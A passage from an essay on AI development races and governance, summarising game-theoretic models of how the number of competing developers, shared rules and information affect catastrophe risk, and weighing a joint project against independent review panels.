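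s = μ / (en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster when e is 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
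| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When μ is large, skill matters more and cutting corners helps a team less. If teams also know only their own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner is more likely to be capable enough not to need to take risks. In most other cases, adding teams makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that it is never more dangerous for teams to know nothing about capability than to know something.

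These results depend on strong assumptions. Each team chooses its safety level once, only the winner can cause a disaster, and no team learns from another's accidents. The model therefore includes the pressure that rivals put on one another but not the possibility that they find mistakes in one another's work.

### What later models change

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms is dangerous because it shifts resources from safety to speed.

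Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separated two reasons for racing. A developer that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In this model, a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the industry's total hazard (the accumulated risk of catastrophe) by at least

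Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With Gan's figures, this threshold is 5.0% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Under a common rule set to maximise their joint profit, the developers would accept the delay for only 0.25%.

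In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These figures are illustrative, because Gan fitted the model to the 75%, which comes from an AI Futures Project scenario. Gan assumes at first that adding a developer doesn't by itself add danger. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, a fourth or fifth can make the others race slightly less hard, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

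In the same model, the number of developers matters less than whether one rule binds them all. Three developers under a common rule on research speed have a 6% chance of catastrophe. If only one of the three adopts that speed, the chance is 57%, even though the other two slow down somewhat. This is another reason to doubt pledges that bind a single firm, like the one Anthropic dropped.

Developers won't necessarily race, even if no rule restrains them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pausing to let safety knowledge catch up is. At intermediate levels of risk, either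 can happen. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium.

Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong and colleagues on information. They find that pausing together becomes harder if firms can hide their latest AI models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they can't use information to catch a cheat. Real developers release new AI models every few months and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems more realistic on this point. But it has only two firms, so we can't infer from it whether ten could keep pausing together.

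### Can larger firms afford better safety work?

A small developer may not be able to afford the review that a large one can. Suppose a good set of safety tests costs $40 million to design and $2 million to run on each model. One large firm would pay $42 million to test one model. Ten small firms would pay $420 million in total if each designed its own tests and ran them on one model, but some would probably choose cheaper tests instead.

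The small firms could share the tests for $60 million. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that developers work together on safety research, partly to avoid a race to the bottom. But firms that share tests can all miss the same faults. In this example, the other $360 million would buy nine more sets of tests, which are worth having only if they catch different faults.

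A firm with more money won't necessarily spend it on caution. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of disaster depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

The accidents of 2026 are weak evidence that bigger firms are more careful. Google and Meta are far larger than Anthropic, but Anthropic found the fault behind all three firms' accidents in Irregular's tests. The three firms make a poor comparison of large and small developers, though, because all of them are rich by ordinary standards. Also, a small firm that never ran such tests couldn't have had the same accident, so its record would look better.

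### The case for one joint project

If rivalry causes the danger, developers could reduce it by merging. Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. A single project would have no domestic rival, could give its reviewers all its records, and could stop with a single decision. It could also pay for several separate safety teams without the risk that a competitor was spending the same money on speed.

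If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing something disastrous, there is a 23% chance that at least one does. Merging them into one project therefore reduces the danger as long as that project's chance of releasing something disastrous is below 23%, even if its judgement is worse than each separate developer's.

That margin is large, but the merger could use up much of it. Anthropic searched its test records because OpenAI had disclosed an accident, and a joint project would have no competitor whose disclosures could prompt such a search. The project's staff might soon share one view of the risks. If its teams missed 24% of flaws, as in the worse one-firm case of the two-level model, and it launched whenever nobody objected, the merger would no longer help.

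A separate worry is that a single project would give its leaders control of the most capable AI systems, with no rival able to offer the public an alternative. In a rough note titled *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought weighed the arguments for centralising Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Forethought found it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but tentatively guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. It recommended improving whichever arrangement comes about instead of pushing for a single project.

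A Western project would also leave out foreign developers. With five Western developers and one Chinese one, each with an independent 5% chance of a disastrous release, the chance of at least one such release is 26%. Merging the five would lower this to about 10%, if the joint project were as careful as each of them had been. The remaining rivalry would be between countries, which might be more hostile to one another than companies are. An international project could in principle avoid that rivalry, but it would concentrate power even further. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines what a good version of such a project would look like.

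Gan's results suggest that developers could get much of the benefit without merging, since three developers under a common rule are far safer in that model than two without one. Separate developers could also still criticise one another. But someone would have to detect cheating, and an agreement among competitors to slow down may raise antitrust problems.

### Many reviewers and few deployers

We could try to get both benefits by letting only a few firms launch the most dangerous models while many separate bodies review them. With reviewers like those in the table, a panel of five that requires four approvals accepts 74% of good projects and 3% of bad ones, which is better on both counts than a hierarchy of two. Two developers with separate panels would, between them, launch 93% of good projects and 6% of bad ones.

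Giving each reviewer a veto would work less well. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies when any one member of a group can block an action, since one mistaken objection is enough to stop a good project. If ten reviewers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, they will block about 40% of good projects.

In a vote, four reviewers could overrule one who has found a serious fault that they missed. The panel could instead require the developer to fix any fault a reviewer can demonstrate, even if the others disagree. It would then vote only on matters of judgement, such as whether a small remaining risk is acceptable.

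The panel's errors would also have to be fairly independent. If a shared misconception makes all the reviewers approve the same one in ten bad projects, the panel accepts about 13% of bad projects instead of 3%. Four of the five reviewers could come from universities, non-profits and government bodies with different methods, and the fifth from a rival developer. The rival's reviewer would know the technology best, but their employer would gain from a delay, which is another reason to give them one vote rather than a veto.

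Adding reviewers also adds people who know dangerous secrets, so the unilateralist's curse applies to reviewers too. If ten reviewers learn how to build something harmful, and each independently has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding that the public should know, the chance that the secret gets out is 18%. The developer could limit this risk by giving only two or three reviewers the dangerous details and letting the rest examine everything else.

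A panel would need the power to stop work, which embedded evaluators lack, including training and testing as well as launches. The requirement to have a panel would also have to apply to every firm able to build such a model. Otherwise, a firm without a panel could go ahead with a project that another firm's panel had rejected.

Limiting the number of deployers could eventually make reviewers less skilled. The committee that examined the American weapons laboratories worried that people who never design anything become worse at judging designs, and the same could happen to AI reviewers who have never trained a large model. They could keep some of their skill by training smaller models or by working at a developer for a few years. But small models may not show the faults that appear in the largest ones, and reviewers who have worked at a developer may bring its assumptions to their reviews.
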